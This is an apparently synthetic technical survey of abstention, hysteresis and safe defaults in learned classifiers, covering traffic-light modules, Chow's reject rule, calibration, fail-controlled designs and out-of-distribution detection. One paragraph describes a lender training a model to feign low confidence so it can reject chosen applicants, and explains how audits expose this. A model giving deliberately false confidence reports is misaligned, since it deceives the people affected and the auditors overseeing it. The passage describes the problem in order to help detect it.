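# Abstention, Hysteresis and Safe Defaults in Safety-Critical Learned Classifiers

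## What an undetermined output, hysteresis and a safe default are

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a camera image "red light" or "green light", or a chest scan "tumour" or "no tumour". In a learned classifier, a training procedure fits the sorting rule to labelled examples, so nobody writes it by hand. The fitted rule makes some mistakes, and in a car, a clinic or a chemical plant, some of those mistakes hurt people.

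Engineers limit the harm from classifier errors with a few mechanisms around the classifier. An undetermined output is an explicit answer meaning "no label", and a classifier that gives it abstains. Hysteresis makes the output depend on past as well as present evidence, so that changing the output takes more evidence than keeping it. A safe default is the label or action the system uses when it has no reliable classification.

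### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers compute one number per class and pick the class with the largest. In a neural network the last step is usually softmax, which rescales the numbers so that, like probabilities, they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Softmax does not guarantee this, and many classifiers are not calibrated. The largest number serves as the confidence score, and the system acts on the answer only if that score reaches a threshold.

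Suppose a pedestrian detector brakes the car whenever its score for "pedestrian" reaches 0.5. A plastic bag that scores 0.6 causes a false alarm, and a person in dark clothes who scores 0.4 is missed. Raising the threshold to 0.7 prevents the false alarm but not the miss, and lowering it to 0.3 does the reverse. No threshold gets both right, because the bag scores higher than the person.

Abstention adds another possible answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define an abstaining model as

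$$m(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if the system accepts the prediction} \\ \varnothing & \text{if it rejects the prediction} \end{cases}$$

where $h(x)$ is the ordinary prediction for input $x$ and $\varnothing$ means that no label comes out. They separate two grounds for rejection. An input may be ambiguous, because two classes overlap there or because the model is too simple to draw the true boundary; more training data would not help in either case. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training set, as when a sensor breaks.

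Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. A classifier that has to label all 1,000 inputs might get 60 wrong. If a threshold then withholds the label on 100 inputs, including 42 of the 60 errors, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk falls from 6% to 18/900, or 2%. The threshold also withholds 58 correct answers, and someone has to deal with all 100 withheld cases. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad a withheld label is compared with a wrong one. The 18 remaining errors, which the system passed on as good, are what *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls "silent" failures.

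### One image and a stream of images

A hospital classifier may judge each scan once, but a classifier in a car receives perhaps 30 camera images, or frames, a second and gives a new output for each. If it judges every frame on its own, the output can flicker, changing back and forth while the real situation stays the same. Alarm engineers call this chattering. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detector for small on-board computers, gives the typical case. The detector finds an object with high confidence, but in the next frame a partial occlusion, a change of light or motion blur pushes the score below the threshold, although the object is still visible.

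Tests on still images do not reveal the problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran three published traffic-sign readers on the night-time driving videos that supplied a benchmark's still images. The systems scored 90 to 94% on the stills and 60 to 71% on the videos in mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. The camera and routes were the same, but the benchmark's creators had discarded frames with severe glare or blur, which a car has to process.

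Hysteresis is the usual remedy for flicker. A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 °C might switch the heating on below 19 and off only above 21. At 20 the heating can be on or off, depending on which limit the room last crossed. A classifier can apply the same rule to its score, entering a state at 0.7 and leaving it only below 0.5. Successive scores of 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.61 would flip the output at every frame if there were a single threshold of 0.6. Here they leave the state unchanged because they all fall inside the deadband, the range between the two limits.

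Counting frames has a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues built a sign reader, Edge-TSR, that keeps the last five classifications of each sign and locks a label that appears in at least three of them with a high enough average confidence. To replace it, another label must also appear three times and have an average confidence higher than the locked label's by a set margin. With the lock, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the label changed fell from 2.23% to 0.69%, and accuracy rose from 65.17% to 75.33%. Mishra and colleagues point out that stability and accuracy are separate measures, since a reader can give the same wrong label in every frame.

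Hysteresis delays the response to real changes because it requires more evidence before the output switches. The time from the real change to the change in the output is the detection delay. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), a system that recognises road works turned on its advisory a median of 39 frames, or 1.3 seconds, from the correct moment. A car at 100 km/h covers 36 metres in that time. The mean error was 2.7 seconds, because a few errors were very large. These figures include early switches as well as late ones, so they measure timing error rather than pure delay.

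A moving car also has to do something while the label is missing, and the safe default is the action chosen in advance for that case. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model Y manual, describes a very cautious default, in which the car slows for every traffic light it detects, including green lights and lights that are off, and stops at the line unless the driver confirms that it should go on. Whether a default is safe depends on the situation. Braking to a halt is sensible before a junction but dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

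### Distribution shift

Designers choose thresholds, frame counts and defaults on the data they have. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and what the system meets in use. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the basic forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

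Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The glare and blur that the traffic-sign benchmark left out are another example.

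Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, $p(y)$, while the members of each class look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of infections, where prevention makes the disease rarer but patients who have it show the same signs. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. If one patient in ten is infected, 47% of those with the symptom have the disease. If prevention reduces infection to one patient in a hundred, the figure falls to about 7%, and a classifier that learned the old figure overstates the risk about sixfold. Hodge and colleagues draw label shift as the arrival of a new class, which is the extreme case because the class's frequency is zero in training and above zero in use.

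Concept shift is a change in the relation $p(y \mid x)$ while the inputs stay the same. If a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some readings that were correctly labelled normal should now be labelled hypertensive. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that follows students' learning, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest form of shift to adapt to, because $p(y \mid x)$ is what a classifier tries to learn. A monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect concept shift.

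Real changes often mix these forms. In one of Hodge and colleagues' examples, a car built for American roads is shipped to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ and some signs and signals have different meanings.

### The traffic-light module of Apollo 2.0

The traffic-light module of Apollo 2.0, an early published design, uses abstention, memory and a safe default. Apollo is driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, which showed version 2.0 in January 2018 and meant it for simple urban streets, according to TechNode's *Baidu unveils Apollo 2.0 at CES 2018* (2018). Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes the module step by step. The module outputs one of five states: red, yellow, green, black or unknown.

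The car's map stores where the traffic lights are, and the software projects those positions into the images of a telephoto and a wide-angle camera. It uses the camera with the longest focal length that has all the lights in view. Because the map and the car's estimate of its position are never exact, a neural network called the Rectifier then searches an enlarged area around each projected position for the light's exact outline. If it finds no light, the light's status is "unknown".

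A second network, the Recognizer, computes the probabilities of four states for each outline: black, red, yellow and green. The module accepts the most probable state only if its probability is large enough (the document gives no figure). Otherwise it sets the status to "black".

The last step, the Reviser, compares the result with earlier ones. It saves a definite colour and passes it on. If the status is black or unknown, it repeats the saved colour, provided that colour had been certain for some time. The document is inconsistent about unknown results, which skip the Reviser in one passage and are repaired by it in another. Finally, the Reviser changes any yellow that follows red back to red until green appears, on the reasoning that yellow comes only between green and red, so a yellow after red must be a misreading.

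The table follows one light through seven frames. It assumes a threshold of 0.8 and lets a single definite reading count as certain.

| Frame | Real light | Top class and probability | Recognizer | Final output | Mechanism at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red, 0.95 | red | red | none |
| 2 | red | red, 0.55 | black | red | abstention, then memory |
| 3 | red | yellow, 0.85 | yellow | red | safe default |
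| 4 | green | green, 0.93 | green | green | none |
| 5 | green | green, 0.60 | black | green | abstention, then memory |
| 6 | yellow | yellow, 0.65 | black | green | abstention, then memory |
| 7 | yellow | yellow, 0.90 | yellow | yellow | none |

This design's abstention output, "black", covers both a light that is dark and a light whose colour is unclear, so the rest of the car cannot distinguish a power cut from a smudged lens. Having no class for dark lights is worse, though. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student competition car whose detector had learned only red and green. Its output was close to random for lights that were switched off, and the team had to write a separate program to recognise them.

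Frame 6 shows that memory is not safe in itself. When a frame is uncertain, the Reviser repeats the previous colour, whether red or green, so if the light is hidden just as it changes from green, the car continues to act on the old green. This is a weak form of hysteresis, because one definite frame is enough to change the colour. If a single frame misreads a red light as green with a confidence of 0.9, the Reviser outputs green.

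*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later traffic-light module that needs two green frames to switch from red to green, but only one red frame to switch back. The module gives the last three frames weights of 3, 2 and 1, newest first, multiplies each weight by 3 for red, 2 for green or 1 for yellow, and outputs the color with the highest total. After a run of red, one green frame scores 3 × 2 = 6 against (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 for red, so the output stays red. With a second green frame, green wins by 10 to 3. After a run of green, a single red frame wins by 9 to 6.

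Apollo's yellow rule also favours red, so it errs on the side of caution when its assumption fails. In Britain and Germany, signals show red and yellow together before green. A reading of yellow would be partly right there, and the rule would hold the car at red for a moment longer than necessary. If the rule favoured green, the same false assumption would send the car into the junction early.

Other designs put the default in the car's response rather than the label. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), the output for a light whose colour the system cannot recognise is "off", and the car stops for it as it would for red. A planner table on ROS Index for Autoware, an open-source driving system, has the entry "If info is UNKNOWN, STOP". In Autoware Foundation's *Traffic Light*, the car stops if it found the signal and then lost it for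 too long, but passes if it never found the signal. It also ignores a stop signal that has lasted less than a set time, to prevent chattering. This last rule favours going, and makes driving smoother but braking slightly later.

These mechanisms have drawbacks. When a classifier withholds a label, someone else has to handle the case, and waiting for more frames leaves the car less distance in which to react. A car that stops whenever it has no clear signal may never start again, so the Zeus team limited their car's wait at a light to 60 seconds. The settings also come from one set of data and may not suit another. On a video of unfamiliar signs, Edge-TSR's accuracy was 37.05%, against 75.33% in dense city traffic. Mishra and colleagues found that its main failure on unknown signs was a wrong label with high confidence. A confidence threshold accepts such a label, and a lock can then keep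 it from changing. How large are these drawbacks, and does each mechanism still work when the inputs change?

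## Abstaining when the classifier is unsure

A designer can calculate when abstaining has a lower expected loss than labeling an input, given the probability of each class and the losses from a withheld label and a wrong one. The calculation dates to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the result as a threshold on the highest class probability.

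### Chow's rule

Say that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and an abstention costs $d$. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. The label $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, which is therefore also its expected cost. The cheapest label is the most probable class, at $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. An abstention costs $d$ whatever the true class is, so the classifier should abstain when

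$$1 - \max_k p_k(x) > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \max_k p_k(x) < 1 - d.$$

If an error has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of 0.1, the classifier should abstain when its highest class probability is below 0.9. For example, if a scan has a probability of 0.85 for "tumour" and 0.15 for "no tumour", labelling it "tumour" has an expected penalty of 0.15, so the classifier should abstain. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.2, the classifier should label the scan "tumour".

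If the penalty for abstaining, $d$, is high enough, the rule never abstains. With two classes, this happens once $d$ reaches 0.5, because the higher probability is never below 0.5. With ten classes, it happens once $d$ reaches 0.9.

The abstention rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probabilities fall, not on their exact values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with $d = 0.2$, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the same label. The paper uses this to train classifiers that can abstain without first estimating the probabilities.

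### When one error is worse than another

A car that mistakes a red light for green may kill someone, which is much worse than holding up traffic by mistaking green for red. Suppose, for illustration, that we assign a loss of 1,000 to a false green, 10 to a false red and 1 to abstaining, which means outputting "undetermined". If the light is red with probability $r$ and otherwise green, the expected loss is $1000r$ for outputting green, $10(1-r)$ for outputting red and 1 for abstaining.

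Green has a lower expected loss than abstaining when $1000r < 1$, which means $r$ is below 0.001. Red has a lower expected loss than abstaining when $10(1-r) < 1$, which means $r$ is above 0.9. The system should abstain when $r$ is between these limits.

| P(red) | Cost of "green" | Cost of "red" | Cost of "undetermined" | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1 | green |
| 0.03 | 30 | 9.7 | 1 | undetermined |
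| 0.6 | 600 | 4.0 | 1 | undetermined |
| 0.95 | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | red |

In the second row, the light is 97% likely to be green. A single threshold of 0.9 on the top probability would accept that label, with an expected loss of 30.

The undetermined band shrinks as abstaining gets more expensive. If it costs $u$, the system says green below $u/1000$ and red above $1 - u/10$. The two limits meet when

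$$\frac{u}{1000} + \frac{u}{10} = 1, \quad \text{which gives} \quad u = \frac{1000}{101} \approx 9.9.$$

Above that cost, one of the labels is always cheaper than abstaining, however uncertain the light is.

An undetermined output is therefore useful only if it leads to an action with a lower penalty than acting on a label would. A penalty of 1 for abstaining is realistic only if the car can, for example, ease off the accelerator and read the light again in the next frame. If the car stops for an undetermined light exactly as it does for a red one, abstaining has the same consequences as labelling the light red.

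The cost of abstaining also changes from moment to moment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, $c(x)$. Far from the junction, looking again carries almost no penalty, but close to it, an undetermined result forces the car to brake hard. If this cost, $u$, rises from 1 to 5, the limit for green moves from 0.001 to 0.005 and the limit for red drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so most of the cases that leave the undetermined band become red.

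All this depends on the probabilities being accurate near the thresholds. Suppose a light has a true $r$ of 0.005 and the network computes 0.0005. The system outputs green, at an expected cost of 5, when it could have abstained at a cost of 1. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes an alternative method, which tries pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. In theory this gives the same result as Chow's rule, and the paper cites experiments in which it did better on real data. For designers who cannot put numbers on the costs, the paper proposes limiting the share of cases on which the classifier abstains. Thresholds chosen this way still depend on the sample, and a guarantee about new inputs requires further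 statistical analysis.

### Accuracy at every coverage

Designers who do not know the costs can compare classifiers across all thresholds. A selective classifier is a pair $(h, g)$, where $h$ gives the label and $g$ gives the confidence score that the threshold applies to. Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective accuracy, which is 100% minus the selective risk. The accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage.

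For example, a classifier might score ten inputs and be right on all except those with the third and eighth highest scores. Lowering the threshold accepts the inputs one by one, from the highest score to the lowest.

| Coverage | Right labels among those accepted | Selective accuracy | Best possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
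| 80% | 6 of 8 | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 90% | 7 of 9 | 78% | 89% | 11 points |
| 100% | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

At 80% coverage, this classifier is less accurate than it would be without abstaining, because both labels it withholds are correct.

The "best possible" column is the perfect-ordering bound. It belongs to an imaginary score that places every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier has an accuracy of $a$ on all inputs, the bound at coverage $c$ is

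$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

Up to coverage $a$, there are enough right answers to fill the accepted set. Beyond that, the system must also accept wrong ones. The selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is the distance from the curve to the bound.

The curve weights all errors equally, so a classifier whose few remaining errors are all false greens can have an excellent curve and still be a bad choice for a car. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, list this as a limitation of the bound and say that errors of unequal severity would need a more general version.

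### What makes up the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- Bayes noise, $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$, comes from inputs that are truly ambiguous, so that even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
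- Approximation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, comes from a model that is too simple to reach the best possible rule.
- Ranking error, $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$, is the accuracy lost because the score places some hard inputs above easier ones.
- Statistical noise, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, comes from measuring on a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the set's size, so four times the data halves it.
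- The remainder, $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$, covers incomplete training and distribution shift.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of 500 easy inputs and 80% of 500 hard ones. At 50% coverage, the upper bound on accuracy is 100%. Accepting only the easy inputs would give 99% accuracy. If the actual score ranks 400 easy and 100 hard inputs highest, accuracy is 95.2%, which is 4.8 points below the bound. Ranking error accounts for 3.8 of those points. The remaining point comes from mistakes on easy inputs, which sorting by difficulty cannot remove.

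The formula gives an upper limit, and its terms overlap. Rabanser and Papernot measure noise and approximation error on the inputs that the system accepts, so those two terms already include errors on inputs accepted because of poor ranking. In the example, the two terms total 4.8 points, and adding ranking error raises the limit to 8.6. Approximation error here means the distance from the best possible rule, as the paper's text describes it. The paper's printed formula is wrong, because it gives an error of 1 for a certain and correct answer of class 0. The five terms are more useful as a list of causes to check than as amounts to add up.

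The experiments show that the causes matter. Rabanser and Papernot average the gap over all coverages, so 0.03 means three percentage points. With Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average gap was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The second comparison probably exaggerates the role of noise, because the quarters reflect how far people and models agreed on the answers, and they can also disagree about a question that is hard but not noisy.

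### Calibration and ranking

Better calibration often has no effect on abstention at a given coverage. Suppose an engineer replaces every score $s$ with $s^2$. Scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 become 0.90, 0.85 and 0.77, but their order stays the same. A system that accepts the top-scoring half of its inputs therefore accepts the same inputs as before and makes the same errors on them. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the order.

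The values of the scores matter when the threshold is fixed. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, squaring the scores lowers coverage because fewer inputs pass. Chow's rule sets the threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions, so it needs scores that are accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. A system can rank its answers perfectly and still abstain far too often or too rarely because its scores are badly calibrated. Recalibration fixes this, but it does not help when a wrong answer ranks above right ones.

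The most common method of recalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by one number, $T$, before softmax turns them into probabilities. With three or more classes, this can change how inputs rank by top probability, though with two classes it never does. Rabanser and Papernot show this with two inputs, one with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T = 1$ their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Other researchers have measured small gains from these changes in ranking.

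*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the average gap, then the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy). Lower is better for both.

| Score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
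| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but did not change the gap. The ensemble had a larger calibration error than the rescaled network, but its gap was about a quarter smaller. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18, a larger standard design, narrowed the gap more than any change of score did.

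Some forms of recalibration make abstention worse. Histogram binning gives all scores within a range the same value, so the system can only choose at random which inputs in that range to abstain on. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for selective classification. They also advise against methods that rescale each class separately, which lowered ranking quality in earlier tests.

Calibration can also expose dishonest abstention. Rabanser shows that a lender could train a model to report low confidence for chosen applicants while its predictions for them stay accurate, then turn them away as "uncertain" cases. An auditor with suitable test data can detect this because the model is right about those applicants much more often than its confidence implies.

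### Ways to compute the score

The highest softmax probability requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. Rabanser and Papernot cite a large comparison that found it hard to outperform. Its weakness is that it relies on a single network to score its own answer.

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Suppose one network's top probability is 0.9 for input A and 0.8 for input B. Four more networks all agree with it about B, at 0.8 each. For A, two agree with it at 0.9 and two give 0.9 to the other class. The averages are 0.58 for A and 0.8 for B, so A now has the lower confidence. In this way, ensembles find some of the confident mistakes that rescaling leaves in place. However, five networks need about five times the computation, which is a real problem on a car's on-board computer.

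Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, get a similar signal by saving copies of one network during training and giving a lower score to inputs on which the copies disagree with the final predicted label. The method did better than earlier ones on standard benchmarks. It avoids training several networks, but the saved copies still have to process each new input.

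A trained reject output makes abstention part of the learning task. Some designs add an extra "abstain" class, and others add a second output that decides whether to accept the label. Self-adaptive training, in the table above, adds an abstain class and also replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) argues that such designs perform well mainly because training produces a better classifier, and that the learned reject output contributes little. The paper reports better results from keeping the trained classifier but using its ordinary class scores, instead of the reject output, to decide when to abstain. An engineer who compares a trained reject output with plain softmax on a differently trained network can easily attribute to the reject output an improvement that came from the classifier.

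The remaining option is an error predictor, a second model trained to identify when the classifier is wrong. It can use the classifier's internal features, which contain more information than the final probabilities. It needs examples that the classifier did not train on, because a large network makes few mistakes on its own training set.

Rabanser and Papernot use an error predictor to test other scores. They train the classifier on 80% of the training data and the error predictor on the other 20%. If the predictor forecasts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ordering can be improved. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the predictor learned little beyond what the confidence scores already contained. On CIFAR-100, it clearly outperformed softmax, with or without temperature scaling, but had almost no advantage over self-adaptive training or the ensemble.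 On photographs of 196 car models, it improved on every method except the ensemble. Failure to improve on a score is weaker evidence than success, because a better predictor might still find an improvement.

Which score ranks best also depends on how researchers summarise the risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposes a measure that averages the risk of undetected errors over all coverages. In a comparison of 13 scores on six data sets, this measure changed the rankings substantially on five of the data sets. A designer who knows the coverage the system will run at can avoid the problem by comparing scores at that coverage.

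### Tests of fail-controlled classifiers

In a complete system, the score is one of several possible reasons to withhold a label. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) adapts nine designs from the engineering of critical systems. All are meant to turn wrong labels into rejections, which the rest of the system can handle.

| Design | When it withholds the label |
|---|---|
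| Self-checking classifier | its built-in measure of trust is too low |
| Watchdog timer | the answer takes unusually long or comes unusually fast |
| Input processor | a checker finds the input suspicious |
| Output processor | the top probability is too low |
| Safety wrapper | either the input check or the output check fails |
| Recovery blocks | none of several classifiers, tried in turn, is confident |
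| Voting | too few classifiers agree |
| Weighted voting | too few agree, with more reliable ones counting for more |
| Stacking | a further classifier, which reads the others' outputs, rejects |

Common classifiers have no built-in measure of how far their outputs can be trusted that a self-checking design could use. The right setting for a watchdog timer depends on the hardware.

The tests used three sets of images and three sets of machine data: network traffic with attacks (CICIDS18), records of failures in a control system (MetroPT) and records of software errors (ARANCINO). Khokhar and colleagues removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data, so that 8% to 20% of each test set was of a kind the classifier had never seen. The output processor rejected every answer with a top probability below 0.8.

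These results are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The input checker was Extra Trees, another tree-based model. The error and rejection columns list shares of all inputs.

| Data | Design | Errors without rejection | Errors left | Rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | output processor | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 30% |
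| CICIDS18 | input processor | 12.3% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 44% |
| CICIDS18 | safety wrapper | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| MetroPT | output processor | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 7% |
| MetroPT | input processor | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.6% |
| MetroPT | safety wrapper | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.2% |
| ARANCINO | output processor | 6.2% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 21% |
| ARANCINO | input processor | 6.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 66% |
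| ARANCINO | safety wrapper | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |

The last column relates these tests to Chow's costs. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $d$, a design lowers the total cost when $d$ is less than the share of its rejections that were errors. The safety wrapper on CICIDS18 removed four fifths of the errors, but more than half of the labels it withheld were right, so it lowers the total cost there only if $d$ is below 0.44.

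The output processor had almost no effect on the random forest, which rarely gave a top probability below the 0.8 threshold. It had no effect on a single decision tree, which gave every answer a probability of 1. With logistic regression on CICIDS18, the same threshold cut errors from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62.1% of all inputs. The same threshold can therefore reject almost nothing from one classifier and most inputs from another. Khokhar and colleagues also chose 0.8 after seeing the experimental results. Comparing the classifiers at equal coverage would show more clearly which has the better confidence score.

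The result on MetroPT was near-perfect, with about 500 times fewer errors, because the input processor rejected every oil-leak failure. These failures made up 12% of the test set and were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier was reliable on everything else. On ARANCINO, a simpler checker left 4.4% errors instead of 1.8%. The paper does not describe what data the checkers were trained on, and a checker trained on examples of the faults withheld from the classifier would have had a much easier task.

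On images, the results were reversed. Averaged over the three image sets, the DenseNet network with an input processor rejected 3.2% of inputs and got 18.1% wrong. With an output processor, it rejected 32.7% and got 5.1% wrong. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the same input processor rejected between 83% and 99% of altered images across the sets. Altered images made up a fifth of each test set, so rejecting them at those rates should alone have produced an overall rejection rate of about 18%.

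Among the designs that combine several classifiers, voting left the fewest errors overall. Recovery blocks depend on their last classifier. When Khokhar and colleagues ended the chain with a decision tree that never abstains, the whole chain stopped abstaining on the machine data.

Stacking was the only design that produced more correct labels than the original classifier. Its final classifier learned that inputs the other classifiers rejected were usually attacks or faults, and it labeled them that way instead of abstaining. This works when the only labels are normal and abnormal. Stacking performed poorly on images with seven or more classes, where a rejection does not point to any particular label.

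The limits of a confidence threshold are clearest in the tests that used only unseen inputs. The output processor on the random forest rejected none of the new attacks in CICIDS18, 4% of the new errors in ARANCINO and none of the new failures in MetroPT. The random forest gave nearly all of these inputs a label with a probability of at least 0.8.

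## Abstaining when the input is unfamiliar

Neural networks, like Khokhar and colleagues' random forest, can confidently label kinds of input that were missing from their training data. Using a stricter confidence threshold does not reliably prevent this.

### Why confidence can be high on a strange input

A classifier's scores only compare the known classes with one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that then receives a picture of an aeroplane. The softmax scores for "cat" and "dog" must sum to 1, so if the aeroplane happens to share a feature that separated dogs from cats in training, "dog" scores close to 1. Training did not require the network to learn how either animal differs from an aeroplane.

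Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a more general result. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative values and passes positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top score and the others almost always grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes and a gap that grows by 1 per unit of distance $t$, the top probability is

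$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

which is 73% at a distance of 1, 95% at 3 and 99.995% at 10.

Pixel values have upper and lower limits, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot become arbitrarily high on images. It can still exceed a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. When the scores were based on the networks' outputs, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through on average.

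### Scores for unfamiliarity

A designer can add a second score that measures how unusual the input is. One type uses the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c),$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is their average over training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second. A simpler method takes the distance to the nearest training examples.

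The energy score is $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k(x)$ is the raw score for class $k$. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 12 and 7 give the same top probability, 0.993, as scores of 2 and −3. The energy score is about 12 in the first case and 2 in the second, and an input with a low energy score is treated as unfamiliar. Density methods instead model how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones.

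The remaining option is to check the operating conditions directly. The system measures brightness, contrast or blur, or looks up the weather and time of day, and withholds the label if the conditions fall outside those its designers tested. An inspector can read such rules, but they cover only the conditions somebody thought to list.

Feature distances fail when the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tests on ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than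 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features that suited one set of images did worse on others.

Even a perfect model of the density of familiar inputs can fail to distinguish them from unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Distinguishing them requires comparing how probable the input is among unfamiliar inputs and among familiar ones, but designers rarely know what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

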